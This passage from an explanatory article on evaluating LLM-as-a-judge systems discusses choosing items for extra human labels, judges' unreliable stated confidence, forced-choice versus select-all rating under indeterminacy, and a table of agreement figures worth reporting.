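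The main test used 3,113 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each with labels from 100 people. Using the method to choose which tenth of the questions would get an extra human label removed 83% more error than choosing those with the highest total uncertainty. But choosing the questions with the fewest existing labels worked about as well. All the questions were about equally unfamiliar to the judge, so the test can't show whether the method finds unusually unfamiliar ones.

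A judge's stated confidence was unreliable. In another of Lail's experiments, a judge predicted the rolls of weighted dice from written descriptions. Its average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description contained no useful information and 15 when it almost fully described the die.

The size of the judge's preference may not help either. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, the lead of the top-scoring response was nearly always zero, so it couldn't be used to identify the prompts that most needed checking. When researchers could check only a quarter of the prompts against the reference scores, choosing those with the smallest lead captured 5% of the possible improvement over a random choice. Asking the judge for a range around each score and choosing the prompts with the widest ranges captured 26%.

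### Changing the question people answer

The methods so far keep the human labels unchanged, but requiring a choice between two responses can itself create disagreement. If the judge and all the human raters consider a fifth of pairs tied, but the humans break ties by picking the shorter response and the judge by picking the longer one, agreement falls by 20 percentage points. A well-defined "tie" option would restore those points without any improvement in the judge.

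In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study the general version of this problem, in which a single rater may find several answers reasonable. They compare forced choice with asking raters to select every answer that could reasonably apply, which lets a rater mark a borderline comment as both "toxic" and "not toxic". They prove that forced-choice votes, however many there are, can't show how many raters would select both, unless the instructions give those raters a separate option, such as "maybe".

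Judges differ widely in how they handle these cases. Guerdan and colleagues asked eight models both kinds of question on 11 rating tasks. When a model called a summary not fluent under forced choice, the estimated chance that it would also have accepted "fluent" ranged from 10% to 53% across models. Two judges with the same view of a summary can therefore give different forced-choice answers and get different agreement scores.

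Allowing for several reasonable answers can change which judge looks best. On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of the eight judges by forced-choice agreement and Mistral Small ranked seventh, but Mistral Small ranked first under this approach. Claude's decisions about which comments to filter out were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's.

The 30% figure depends on a simulation. The existing datasets contained only forced-choice answers from people, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often people would have accepted a second answer. They tried values across the range they had measured for the judges. The result shows that forced choice could lead a developer to choose a much worse judge, but not how often this happens with real raters.

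Asking people to select every reasonable answer takes more effort, but a developer may not need to repeat the whole study. In the simulations, asking both the select-all and the forced-choice question about 100 items was enough to correct most of the problem in the remaining forced-choice data. When developers can't collect new labels, the researchers recommend comparing how often people and the judge give each answer, instead of checking only whether their most common answers match.

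### What to report about a judge's agreement

A single agreement rate depends heavily on which pairs the researchers chose. Adding the deliberately bad responses to the best-of-four test raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and the captured gain from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at telling the ordinary responses apart. A useful report therefore describes the pairs and gives results for close ones separately:

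| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Whether the judge will rank models or choose individual responses | A judge can rank models well and still choose poorly between two responses |
| Agreement at several quality gaps, with the number of pairs at each | An average can hide near-chance results on close pairs |
| Who or what measured the gap | If the same person or model supplies both the gap and the correct answer, agreement may fall too steeply |
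| A matched human baseline at each gap | It shows how well a person does at the same task |
| The instructions for ties, and how often people and the judge used them | Different thresholds for a tie can look like different opinions about quality |
| How often the verdict changes after an order swap | It reveals errors without using human labels |
| The share of pairs the judge skipped, and its agreement on all pairs | Abstaining can raise agreement without improving any verdict |

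Researchers should publish the individual human votes with these figures so that others can regroup the pairs or calculate their own baselines. If raters could select more than one answer, the data should include every answer they selected.

The test pairs should also match the intended use, so a developer who plans to choose among several responses from one model needs results on pairs from a single model. In a pilot with 24 prompts of this kind, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* found that GPT-4.1-mini's scores correlated at 0.70 with those of a stronger AI judge, yet its choices captured only 2% of the possible gain. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but it shows that a judge's scores can have a high overall correlation even when it chooses poorly between similar responses.
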